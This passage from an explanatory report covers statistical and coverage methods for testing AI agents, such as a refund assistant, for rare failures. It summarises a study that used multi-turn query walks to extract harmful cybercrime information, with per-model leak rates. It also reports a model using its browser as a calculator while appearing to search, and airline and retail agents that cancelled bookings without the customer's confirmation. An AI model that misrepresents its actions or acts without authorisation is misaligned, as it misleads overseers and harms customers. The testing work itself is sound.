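A fitted curve can also mislead by letting results on short tasks change the estimates for long ones. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), changed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The results on longer tasks were unchanged, so the drop came from the fit. METR's curve has only two parameters, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and raise its predictions for very long tasks. Removing those failures made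 the curve steeper.

Barry tried several other curves and found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the log-logistic versions and the Weibull curve predicted unseen tasks about equally well. The human times are also uncertain, and he estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

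Measuring a 99% horizon would take much more data. In another note for METR (2026), one of the researchers who developed the time horizon measure estimated that it would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

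### Cutting one task at several lengths

Zhao writes that cutting the same task at several lengths and running each version many times would settle the question. The shop's tester could take one long dispute and record whether the assistant has failed by step 4, step 8 and step 12. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 runs fail in the first four steps, 38 of the remaining 960 in the next four, and 37 of the remaining 922 in the last four. The failure rate is about 4% in each part, so the assistant is not getting worse as the conversation goes on. If 110 of the 922 had failed in the last part, the rate would have tripled. Because all the runs concern the same dispute, a mixture of easy and hard disputes can't explain the result.

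Two other explanations would remain. The simulated customer may be more awkward in some runs than in others, so tasks would again vary in difficulty, though less than before. The tester should therefore keep the customer's behaviour as similar as possible. The last four steps may also be harder in themselves, since issuing a refund is riskier than looking up an order. The tester can check this by giving the assistant the same late step after a much shorter history. Zhao suggests also planting mistakes in some runs, to separate the effect of earlier errors from the assistant's ability to recover.

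*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) partly does this, using families of tasks that require more and more steps. It notes that agents controlling a body, such as a robot, can break down after only a few actions, while web agents may remain reliable over a similar number. A length that is safe for one kind of agent may not be safe for another, so the shop would need to run the experiment on its own disputes.

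## Sampling whole conversations and runs to estimate a failure rate

A tester can also estimate the failure rate of whole conversations directly, by drawing some at random, running each from start to end and counting the failures. This works even with the 2.6 × 10^10 possible eight-turn conversations, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of independent runs, not on how many runs are possible. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 voters is about as precise in a country of 500 million people as in one of five million.

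Sampling estimates the average failure rate over a *test distribution*, the rule by which the tester draws conversations. A sample will probably miss a failure that occurs in one conversation in a billion, but such a failure adds almost nothing to the average.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If the refund assistant fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, 59 runs would all be clean only 4.8% of the time. A tester who gets 59 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. The same calculation requires 299 clean runs for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%, or roughly three divided by the rate. The 95% confidence means that an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% or more would pass the 59-run test at most one time in 20.

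When some runs fail, testers commonly use the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). Its upper limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing as few failures as the test found, or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing as many, or more. Five failures in 100 runs give an interval from 1.6% to 11.3%, and 50 in 1,000 give one from 3.7% to 6.5%. Because only half of the 5% error applies to the upper limit, it takes 72 runs without a failure to put that limit below 5%, compared with 59 when the full 5% applies to it.

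A tester who needs only an upper limit and allows for one failure in advance needs 93 runs to support a rate below 5%. Allowing for two failures raises this to 124 runs. Changing the plan afterwards weakens the claim. For example, a tester might plan 59 runs, get one failure and then add 34 clean runs to reach 93. A tester who follows this practice will pass an assistant with a 5% failure rate about 7.5% of the time.

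The runs also have to be independent draws from the test distribution. Fifty-nine runs of one broken-kettle script would suit an estimate of pass^k, but they provide evidence only about that script.

### Whole runs compared with single steps

Suppose the shop wants to claim that 95% of 50-step runs succeed. If steps fail independently, the multiplication rule requires a success rate of about 99.9% per step, and the zero-failure calculation then requires about 2,920 clean step tests. Fifty-nine clean runs contain 2,950 steps and support the same claim without assuming anything about how the steps are related. The total number of steps is similar for both methods at every run length because, if steps are independent, one clean 50-step run is as likely as 50 clean step tests.

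| Steps per run | Clean step tests needed, if steps are independent | Clean whole runs needed | Steps in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 585 | 59 | 590 |
| 50 | 2,921 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 200 | 11,681 | 59 | 11,800 |

With the union bound, 2,995 step tests without a failure support the claim about 50-step runs, even if the steps are not independent. But each test must start from a history drawn at random from the assistant's own runs, and a tester who has to generate those runs first saves no work by testing single steps.

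Step tests still save money when histories are cheap. A tester with a saved 40-step history can test the next step without paying to run the first 40 again. Step tests can also all run at the same time, whereas the steps of one run must happen in order. Step tests save the most when the state being tested is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involves two orders for the same kettle, testing that situation 299 times would take about 299,000 randomly drawn conversations but only 299 saved or written histories.

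Testing steps separately can appear to save far more trials when a harm requires several unlikely steps in a row. Tests for dangerous abilities often divide a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared position at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a test in which an agent failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. Under their assumptions, these 40 failures show with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of passing all four in a row is below about one in 16,600. Showing the same by running the whole task would take about 61,000 attempts, all of them failures.

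An agent that can keep trying is more dangerous, and how much more depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the start, the 40 results show that the risk of completion stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts at single milestones. If it keeps its progress, they show this for only ten attempts.

These figures assume that no history gives the agent a better chance at a milestone than the prepared position did, which the milestone tests cannot check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails because one hidden factor decides every attempt. If the factor favours the agent 1% of the time, tests of two milestones each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying gives one in 10,000. But the agent completes both milestones 1% of the time, because whenever it can pass one it can pass the other. At the shop, the hidden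 factor might be a stolen phone that gets a fraudster past the identity check, the delivery check and the request for a photograph.

### Random walks over a graph of queries

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sampled conversations in which a user tries to get dangerous information. Their main tests covered 68 harmful goals, with 100 related but milder queries for each goal. The 100 queries for a single goal can form about 9 billion conversations of five different queries, too many to try.

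They built a graph by linking queries that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates, and treated a conversation as a random walk along the links that never visits a query twice. In one version, the walk could end anywhere, and in another, it had to end at a query close to the harmful goal. In a third, the walk tended to move closer to the goal after the model answered a query and further away after it refused. They also drew queries at random without using the links.

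For each goal and each way of drawing conversations, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply gave away the harmful information, and calculated a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. These are the median intervals for the 40 goals related to cybercrime:

| Model | Walk may end anywhere | Walk ends close to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12–37% | 20–47% |
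| gpt-oss-120b | 23–51% | 31–60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26–55% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 40–69% | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47–75% | 54–81% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the method doesn't depend on the model. The columns also show how much a bound depends on the test distribution, as Llama's interval rises by about 17 points when only the rule for the last query changes. None of these intervals gives the failure rate for ordinary users, or for an attacker who plans better than a random walk. In *Lumos* (2025), testers write the distribution as a short program that draws independent samples, so anyone can check what a published bound refers to.

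Even for the chosen distribution, 50 runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the failure rate. A model with no failures in 50 conversations could still have a failure rate of 7.1%. The main tests also produced 1,632 confidence intervals at the 95% level, and up to about 80 of them could miss the true rate.

Wang and colleagues also sent each query to the models by itself. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower limit on the failure rate for conversations was more than five percentage points above the single-query failure rate in 157 of 160 comparisons. The multiplication rule explains part of this difference, since a 10% failure rate per query becomes 41% over five independent queries. The lower limit was more than five points above the failure rate for fixed five-query conversations in only 22 of the 160 comparisons. Wang and colleagues give examples of models that refused a query on its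 own and answered it within a conversation, so earlier turns affected the answer in some cases, but the totals don't show how often.

Unlike the worst-case guarantees of Liu and colleagues, a sampled bound doesn't weaken as conversations get longer.

### Recording when runs fail

Whole runs can also show when failures happen. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts an experiment in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the model could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. The paper counts taking the small reward as a failure and covers 84,540 runs from eight models under 64 conditions.

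They used Kaplan–Meier curves, a method from medical statistics that can include runs that stop early for reasons other than failure. The tester estimates the hazard at each step from the runs still going, then combines these estimates with the chain rule. Suppose that 5 of 100 conversations fail in the first four steps, 15 others then end because the customer is satisfied, and 4 of the remaining 80 fail in the next four steps. Nine per cent of the conversations failed, but the estimated failure rate for conversations that last eight steps is 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). This estimate assumes that customers who left would have been as likely to meet a failure as those who stayed. It will be too low if customers tend to leave just before the assistant would have made a mistake.

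In the experiment, 6.2% of runs failed at the first step. If that rate had continued, only 28% would have lasted all 20 steps, but about 83% did. A forecast based on testing only the first step would therefore have been far too pessimistic. As with METR's tasks, mixing runs with different failure rates could explain the falling rate, since the experiment pooled eight models and 64 conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues addressed this with a regression that estimated the hazard from the step number, model and condition together. They caution that their artificial task doesn't represent real use.

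### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even if a sample of 2,995 runs contains no failures, the true rate could still be almost 100 failures in 100,000 conversations. That may be too many for serious harms, and a larger sample may cost too much.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring the probability that it produces the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities:

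−log *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*c*)

Only one query in *n* has a probability of producing the behaviour higher than *Q*(*n*), so *Q*(*n*) indicates how likely the worst of *n* queries is to produce it. *A* and *c* come from the fit. For example, if *Q* is 0.0045% at 100 queries and 0.67% at 1,000, the left side of the equation has halved from 10 to 5. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the behaviour 8% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 will do so 29% of the time.

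When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried for that kind of forecast, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A developer can use a forecast this rough as a warning that a problem is likely, but not as proof that a rate is below a limit. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which isn't true if attackers adapt to the model. Their experiments used single queries, though a tester could apply the method to saved histories from the shop.

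Another approach is to search for bad replies instead of sampling at random. When sampling finds no failures, its lower limit for the failure rate is zero. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree of possible replies to one prompt, using the model's internal activity to decide which branches look most harmful. Because the model gives an exact probability for every branch, the probabilities of the harmful replies found add up to a true lower limit, even if the internal activity is a poor guide to which branches are harmful. In one test, sampling put the failure rate between zero and 5.2%, and the search showed that it was at least four in ten million. Some of the other limits were as low as 10^−34, which proves that a failure is possible but is too small to matter in practice.

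In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explored the most probable branches first and added up the probabilities of safe replies as well as unsafe ones. This gives an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe reply as well as a lower one, so the method can show that a prompt is safe. With the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method. They also applied it to prompts drawn at random from a distribution of hostile contexts, and found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of that distribution was risky for every model and task.

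Neither search covers a whole run, because the tree would also have to branch at every customer message and tool result, and nobody knows their probabilities.

### How much simulated users differ from real ones

The main objection to sampling whole conversations is that a language model usually plays the customer. Even if all the calculations above are correct, the failure rate they give may differ from the rate with real customers.

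Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in the 165 tasks of τ-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The simulators were more polite than people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

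Four models trained to imitate users gave lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, since these simulators did not behave more like people. A prompt telling another simulator how real customers behave made some features more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The measured success rate also depends on the simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks on which the agent's successes with simulated users ranged from zero to five out of five, and gave them to people in four countries.

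Americans succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, which was set by design. Within each level of difficulty, however, the average gap was 15 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and only 39% on tasks with 60% simulated success. With only five runs per task, chance probably explains part of this, but it doesn't explain the differences between groups of people. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time and speakers of African American Vernacular English 39.4%. Among people aged 55 and over, that gap was 19 points.

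Both studies used people who were paid to play a part, so real customers may behave differently from both these participants and the simulators. But a 14-point gap is nearly three times the 5% failure rate that 59 runs without a failure can rule out. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain.

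### Reweighting, replayed logs and staged release

If the tester knows how real conversations differ from test conversations, reweighting can correct the average failure rate. Suppose disputes make up 2% of the shop's conversations, and the assistant fails in 30 of 100 test disputes and 1 of 400 ordinary tests. The raw failure rate is 6.2%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.25%, or about 0.85%. The tester also learns much more about disputes than from a random sample of 500 conversations, which would contain only about ten disputes.

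Reweighting works badly when the test contains few examples of something real customers often do. If 1% of simulated customers opened with a short message and 29% of real ones did, each conversation with a short opening would need 29 times its original weight. An estimate from 1,000 simulated conversations would then be only about as precise as one from 112 real conversations. Reweighting also cannot correct for behaviour that never appears in the test.

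Testers can replay logged conversations instead of inventing customers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. This tests a single step, but with a real history. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

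Its estimates of the rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst estimate was for how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The method predicted 1.7 instances per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2.

Using histories from an older model was not the main cause of the large errors. When Williams and colleagues separated the causes, old histories accounted for an error of at most a factor of about 2.5, and most of the remaining error came from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as how tools behaved. This is encouraging for testers who want to reuse saved histories, at least for chat and for models as similar as these. But each result covers only one reply, so it doesn't show how a customer would react to the new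 model or how often a whole conversation would fail.

Agents are harder to replay because a new model may call a tool that the old one didn't. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that reruns recorded investigations with a new model and the stored tool results, without touching live systems. At the shop, the stored results wouldn't include what the new assistant needed if it looked up a different order. OpenAI had another language model simulate the missing results, with access to the original run, the code from that time and a database of past tool results. When a model then had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

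Replayed conversations, like any sample, can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million replayed conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest sampling suspicious conversations more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this. That helps only if the tester can guess which conversations are suspicious.

In a staged release, the shop could give the assistant to a small, randomly chosen share of real customers and expand only if the failure rate stays low. With 299 conversations without a failure, it could rule out a failure rate of 1% for customers like those. Ruling out one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations, and any failure would affect a real customer. Fraudsters may also wait until the assistant handles every refund before they study its weaknesses.

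## How much of the space existing test suites reach

If one customer in 1,000 has two orders for the same kettle, a random sample of 299 conversations, the number needed to rule out a 1% failure rate, has a 74% chance of including no such customer. Measuring *coverage* can reveal this kind of gap. Coverage is the share of items on a list, such as tools, program branches or sequences of events, that a test suite has exercised at least once. It doesn't give a failure rate, since a suite can call all six of the shop's tools without showing how often any of them fails. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats untested combinations as the part of the input space where nobody has shown that the software works.

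### Covering combinations of a few factors

Software engineers dealt with combinatorial growth long before language models. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each, which makes 10^20 combinations. They asked how many inputs a typical fault depends on. If a microwave oven fails whenever the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the fault depends on two inputs, and a suite that includes every pair of input values will trigger it.

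One study compared 329 error reports from a NASA data system with earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls, all but three involved only one or two conditions, and the most complex involved four. In an early web browser and an early web server, more than 70% of failures needed only one or two conditions. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40% of the web server's failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and almost 90% from three or fewer values.

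A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for every group of *t* inputs. It can be small because each test covers many combinations. For example, one test of 20 inputs covers 190 pairs of values and 4,845 groups of four. With *v* values per input, the array needs at least *v*^*t* tests, and for fixed *v* and *t* its size grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. For the 20-input device, one tool covered all pairs with 180 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 would cover all groups of four.

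The shop's tester could treat each turn as a factor and the 20 kinds of message as its values. Covering every pair of messages at any two of eight turns takes at least 400 conversations, and covering every combination of three messages at any three turns takes at least 8,000. Covering every combination across all eight turns takes 2.6 × 10^10. Longer conversations add few tests when the tester covers only pairs or triples, because the exponent is the number of messages that interact rather than the number of turns.

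The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this research took place, calls testing all four- to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive". NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* adds that this can't guarantee finding every defect. The evidence comes only from faults that people found and could explain. Of 342 medical recalls, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. A fault that needs ten conditions may also be harder to notice and reproduce.

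### Covering the order of a few events

Some faults depend on the order of events. For example, an assistant might send a refund to a stranger's card if the customer passes the identity check, then changes the card, then asks for the money. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) introduces *sequence covering arrays* for such faults. Each test contains every event exactly once, and the tests together include every possible order of any *t* events, with other events allowed in between.

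Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders. They contain 720 ordered groups of three, and one test covers 120 of these, so at least six tests are necessary. A simple search method found a set of 14. Covering every order of four events took 72. For pairs, two tests are always enough, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* offers ready-made arrays, whose sizes grow slowly:

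| Events | Possible full orders | Tests for every order of 3 | Tests for every order of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 38 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 22 | 134 |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10^47 | 32 | 198 |

The method came from work on a real system in which staff connected devices to a laptop by hand. Its eight steps had 40,320 possible orders, about 7,000 of them valid and distinct. The testers began with a 12-test array for seven of the steps and had to change six of the tests because they ran a scan before opening the application. Testing revealed several errors that depended on the order of more than two steps, so the two-test suite that covers every ordering of two steps would have missed them.

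The shop's tester has less control than they did. A script can make the customer ask for a refund before changing the address, but the assistant decides whether to grant it. If it refuses, a refund followed by an address change remains untested.

### Where free text and long histories strain the assumption

According to the 2004 paper, testing all combinations of a few factors is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and each variable has a small set of discrete values. A conversation with a language model fits neither condition well.

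To get discrete values, the tester must sort messages into kinds and assume that the assistant treats all messages of one kind alike. The choice of kinds also determines what the array guarantees, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes in a study of models that answer questions about images. Suppose the shop's 20 kinds of message combine five subjects with four tones. If each kind is a single value, covering all pairs over eight turns takes at least 400 conversations. If subject and tone are separate factors, the minimum falls to 25. Both suites cover all pairs, but the smaller one might never include an angry refund request followed by a polite change of address, since that sequence fixes four factors.

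Repetition is also hard to cover. A sequence covering array uses each event once, so it can't include a customer who asks for four refunds. An array with turns as factors can include that customer, but a fault that needs four refund requests is a four-way combination, and covering every four-way combination takes at least 160,000 conversations. Other failures, such as those in the many-shot experiments, depend on the accumulated effect of many messages rather than on any small group of them.

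Language models also behave partly at random. In the 14-test array, each order of three events appears about 2.3 times on average. If one of those orders makes the assistant fail 10% of the time, a single run of the array has more than a 75% chance of missing the fault.

*Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) proposes measures that count combinations of values across a series of inputs as well as orders of single events. These would suit conversations better, although the tester would still need to reduce free text to a list of values.

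### Untested branches in agent software

The program around an agent's model, called the *harness*, provides a more definite list of items to cover. It sends the model the history, runs the tools the model asks for and decides what happens next. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and measured how much of each harness the developers' own tests exercised. The study focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as a check that a requested tool exists.

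On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in this code, ranging from 5% in RD-Agent, which does data research, to 93% in Kimi Code, a coding assistant. Kimi Code's developers had built reusable tools for imitating model replies and tool results, which made it easier to test the program in many different situations.

The team then drew 700 conditions (points where the program chooses between branches) at random from this code. Tests had exercised every outcome of 26% of them and no outcome of 50%. They fully covered 63 of the 165 conditions that handle tool calls, but only 14 of the 98 that control *orchestration*, meaning the order of the agent's work. Another 62 of those 98 had no coverage. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a fixed format, whereas orchestration depends on what has accumulated during the run. Coverage was therefore poorest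 in the code where the growth in possible histories matters most. Rules that permit or forbid an action had the best coverage of any type of check, with 15 of 30 fully covered, which is encouraging for a shop that enforces its refund limit in code.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it. The team planted small faults in the model-dependent code, and existing tests detected an average of 34% of them. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault.

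Untested code contained real bugs. The paper's tool, HarnessTester, uses a language model to write tests for uncovered branches. It found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper appeared. It detected only 43 of a set of 250 past bugs, but the best competing tool detected two.

This audit covers only the developers' test suites, so benchmarks that run the whole agent may reach some of the missing branches. The suites also rely heavily on scripted replies in place of the model. Full coverage with such tests would show that the shop's program handles a refund request correctly when the model makes one, but not that the model makes the right request.

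### Unsafe behaviour that benchmarks miss

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, audited three benchmarks for agent safety, using four simulated environments from each. No list exists of every unsafe way to use a set of tools, so they measured coverage indirectly. They used a language model to turn each unsafe case in a benchmark into a rule, such as "the agent must confirm the recipient before sending money", and reduced the rules to a short list for each environment. Their system, SafeAudit, then generated 500 new test cases per environment. It first invented sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, then added users and circumstances. The researchers gave the agent the rules one at a time and removed every case it now handled safely. The *uncovered rate* is the share of the 500 cases that remained unsafe after the last rule.

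This rate averaged about 31% across three older models and all 12 environments. In one of the surviving cases, an agent replied to the correct invoice email but took the payment link from a different, forwarded thread. The refund assistant could make a similar mistake with two orders for the same kettle.

The rate is a doubtful measure of the benchmarks because it depends heavily on which model the agent uses. In one benchmark's email environment, it was 56% with GPT-4o-mini and 10% with GPT-5. An agent that handled all 500 cases safely would have a rate of zero, however narrow the benchmark was. The results are better evidence that following rules drawn from a benchmark doesn't make an agent safe in new situations, at least with weaker models.

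In two environments, Chen and colleagues also calculated the rate for the first 10 cases, the first 20, and larger sets up to 100. It rose and then levelled off, which they take as a sign of diminishing returns. But the rate is the share of cases that were unsafe, so it would level off even if every new unsafe case revealed a different weakness, as long as that share stayed the same. The plateau therefore doesn't show that the search had found most of the unsafe patterns, and the team doesn't claim to have found them all.

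### Testing the boundaries of a workflow

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *boundaries* for points where a customer-service agent must check something before continuing, such as whether the customer confirms a cancellation. Its tool, AgentEval, looks for boundaries using only the chat window. It holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations, sorts the agent's replies into activities, and maps which activities follow which. One map of an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 links. In each test, a simulated user follows a known route to one activity and then does something unexpected, such as asking for a booking's details before saying which booking. The agent writes its own replies throughout, so the test avoids the problem of a scripted history. No test lasts more than ten turns.

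This approach found real faults. A customer asked an airline agent to cancel a trip and withdrew the request in the next message, but the agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. A retail agent cancelled a $360.55 order in much the same way.

AgentEval ran at most 50 boundary tests on each of four agents and covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct boundaries per agent. These counts can't exceed the number of tests, and the share of all boundaries covered is unknown because nobody has a full list of them. For ordinary functions, the tests covered 72% to 95% of 145 documented behaviours, depending on the agent.

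AgentEval also can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the conversation. Lin and colleagues give the example of a tool that silently changes the amount of a refund. To catch this, the shop would need to check its payment records.

The same team's later tool, AdaT², chooses what to test from conditions that the agent mentions in its replies, such as "all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class". It covered between 71 and 147 boundaries per agent, counting only those defined in the agent's instructions, code or knowledge base, but it tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of them. Testing only one side can miss a fault. For example, if the refund limit is 100, an assistant that refuses every refund would pass a test that requests 150, and only a request within the limit, such as 80, would reveal the fault.

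Lin and colleagues also planted eight faults in each of two agents by changing rules in their instructions. They compared three test suites, including one that a language model wrote directly from the exploratory conversations:

| Agent | Test suite | Tests | Boundaries covered | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | AdaT² | 300 | 75 | 8 of 8 |
| Airline | AgentEval | 90 | 71 | 5 of 8 |
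| Airline | Written directly | 126 | 67 | 6 of 8 |
| Retail | AdaT² | 276 | 71 | 4 of 8 |
| Retail | AgentEval | 83 | 70 | 2 of 8 |
| Retail | Written directly | 83 | 60 | 1 of 8 |

The number of boundaries covered was a poor guide to the number of faults found. On the airline agent, AdaT² covered only four more boundaries than AgentEval but found three more faults. At the boundaries those three faults affected, AgentEval had 0, 3 and 1 tests, while AdaT² had 7, 13 and 13. A boundary counts as covered after one test, even if exposing a fault there takes several. With only eight faults per agent, though, a difference of one or two may be due to chance.

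### What a high coverage score supports

In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes five coverage scores for agents, each between 0 and 1. They measure the tools called, the paths taken (sequences of actions and tool calls), the states reached, the extreme values tried in tool inputs, and the language models tested. The overall score is their geometric mean, so it is zero if any of the five is zero.

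The tool score is the easiest to interpret and to raise. A few conversations in which the assistant calls each of its six tools once would bring it to 100%, even if every customer was polite and every order existed.

The path score divides the number of distinct paths seen by an estimate of how many exist. One way to get that estimate is a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area:

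estimated total = *d* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

Here *d* is the number of distinct paths seen, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once, and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the shop's tests produce 40 paths, 20 of them once and 10 twice, the estimated total is 60 and the score is 67%. But the formula estimates only what further runs of similar tests would find. If the tester runs three broken-kettle scripts until every path has appeared at least twice, *f*₁ is zero and the score is 100%, even though no test has included a dispute.

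The number of distinct states has no natural maximum, so Bhardwaj calculates the state score as 1 − *e*^(−*s*/λ). Here *s* is the number of distinct states seen after merging similar ones, and λ is the number expected for that type of agent. With 100 states, the score is 86% if λ is 50 and 39% if λ is 200. Two companies can compare their scores only if they use the same λ and merge states in the same way.

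Bhardwaj also states that a suite that scores at least as high as another on all five measures can be expected to find at least as many faults, under "mild regularity conditions" on how faults are distributed. Without these conditions, a suite is certain to do at least as well as another only if it contains all of the other's tests. For example, a suite that calls five tools but never issues a refund has a higher tool score than one that calls four tools including refunds, but the second suite will probably find more faults if most of them are in refunds.

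A low score is more useful than a high one because it points the tester to a specific gap. If no test has made the refund tool time out, the shop has no evidence about how the assistant handles a timeout and can write a test for it. To learn how often the assistant fails in situations the tests already cover, the tester has to repeat those tests. Ruling out a 5% failure rate for each of the 14 event-order conversations would take 59 runs of each without a failure, or 826 in all.

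## Whether graders can recognise a failure from one step or from the whole run

Testers can count failures only if they can recognise them. At the shop, a program can compare the payment records with the refund that was due. It can't easily detect when the assistant has promised something the shop doesn't offer, so testers often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to check the record of the run.

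### Wrong steps in good runs and right steps in bad ones

Suppose the refund assistant looks up the wrong order, notices that the date doesn't match and looks up the right one. The first lookup was a mistake, but the customer still gets the right refund. Another customer has ordered the same kettle twice, first for 30 and later for 45, and the second kettle is broken. The assistant picks the first order without asking and refunds 30 three steps later, so the shop still owes the customer 15. A step-level test whose history never mentions the second order would pass this refund, because it matches the order the assistant is working on.

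Real runs mix correct and wrong steps. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had people label every step in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. In the customer-service tasks, 8% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and 47% of the steps in failed runs were correct.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, assuming the earlier steps stayed the same and everything afterwards went correctly. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause of the failure. In the kettle example, the cause is the choice of the older order.

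Applying this label to a step requires knowing the rest of the run. The wrong lookup in the first conversation was harmless only because the assistant noticed the date afterwards. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined 50 failed runs and found 381 mistakes, more than seven per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes other than the decisive error in each run. Another 7% went unrepaired but affected nothing, and 31% persisted to the end.

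Taken literally, the definition also covers mistakes that the assistant repaired. Suppose the assistant looks up the wrong order, corrects itself and then pays the wrong amount. The run would have succeeded if the first lookup and everything after it had been correct, so the harmless lookup would count as the earliest decisive error. Qi and colleagues had their annotators separate repaired mistakes from those responsible for the failure. A tester could instead correct one step, let the assistant continue from there 20 times, and measure how much more often it succeeds, but this takes many runs for each suspected step.

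A step-level test needs a label that doesn't depend on what happens later. Fan and colleagues told their automated graders to judge each step only by the information available at that point. They also counted a later step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake that the agent had not corrected. Under these rules the refund of 30 is wrong, and a grader can tell this from the history alone if the history includes both orders.

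### How well models grade runs and steps

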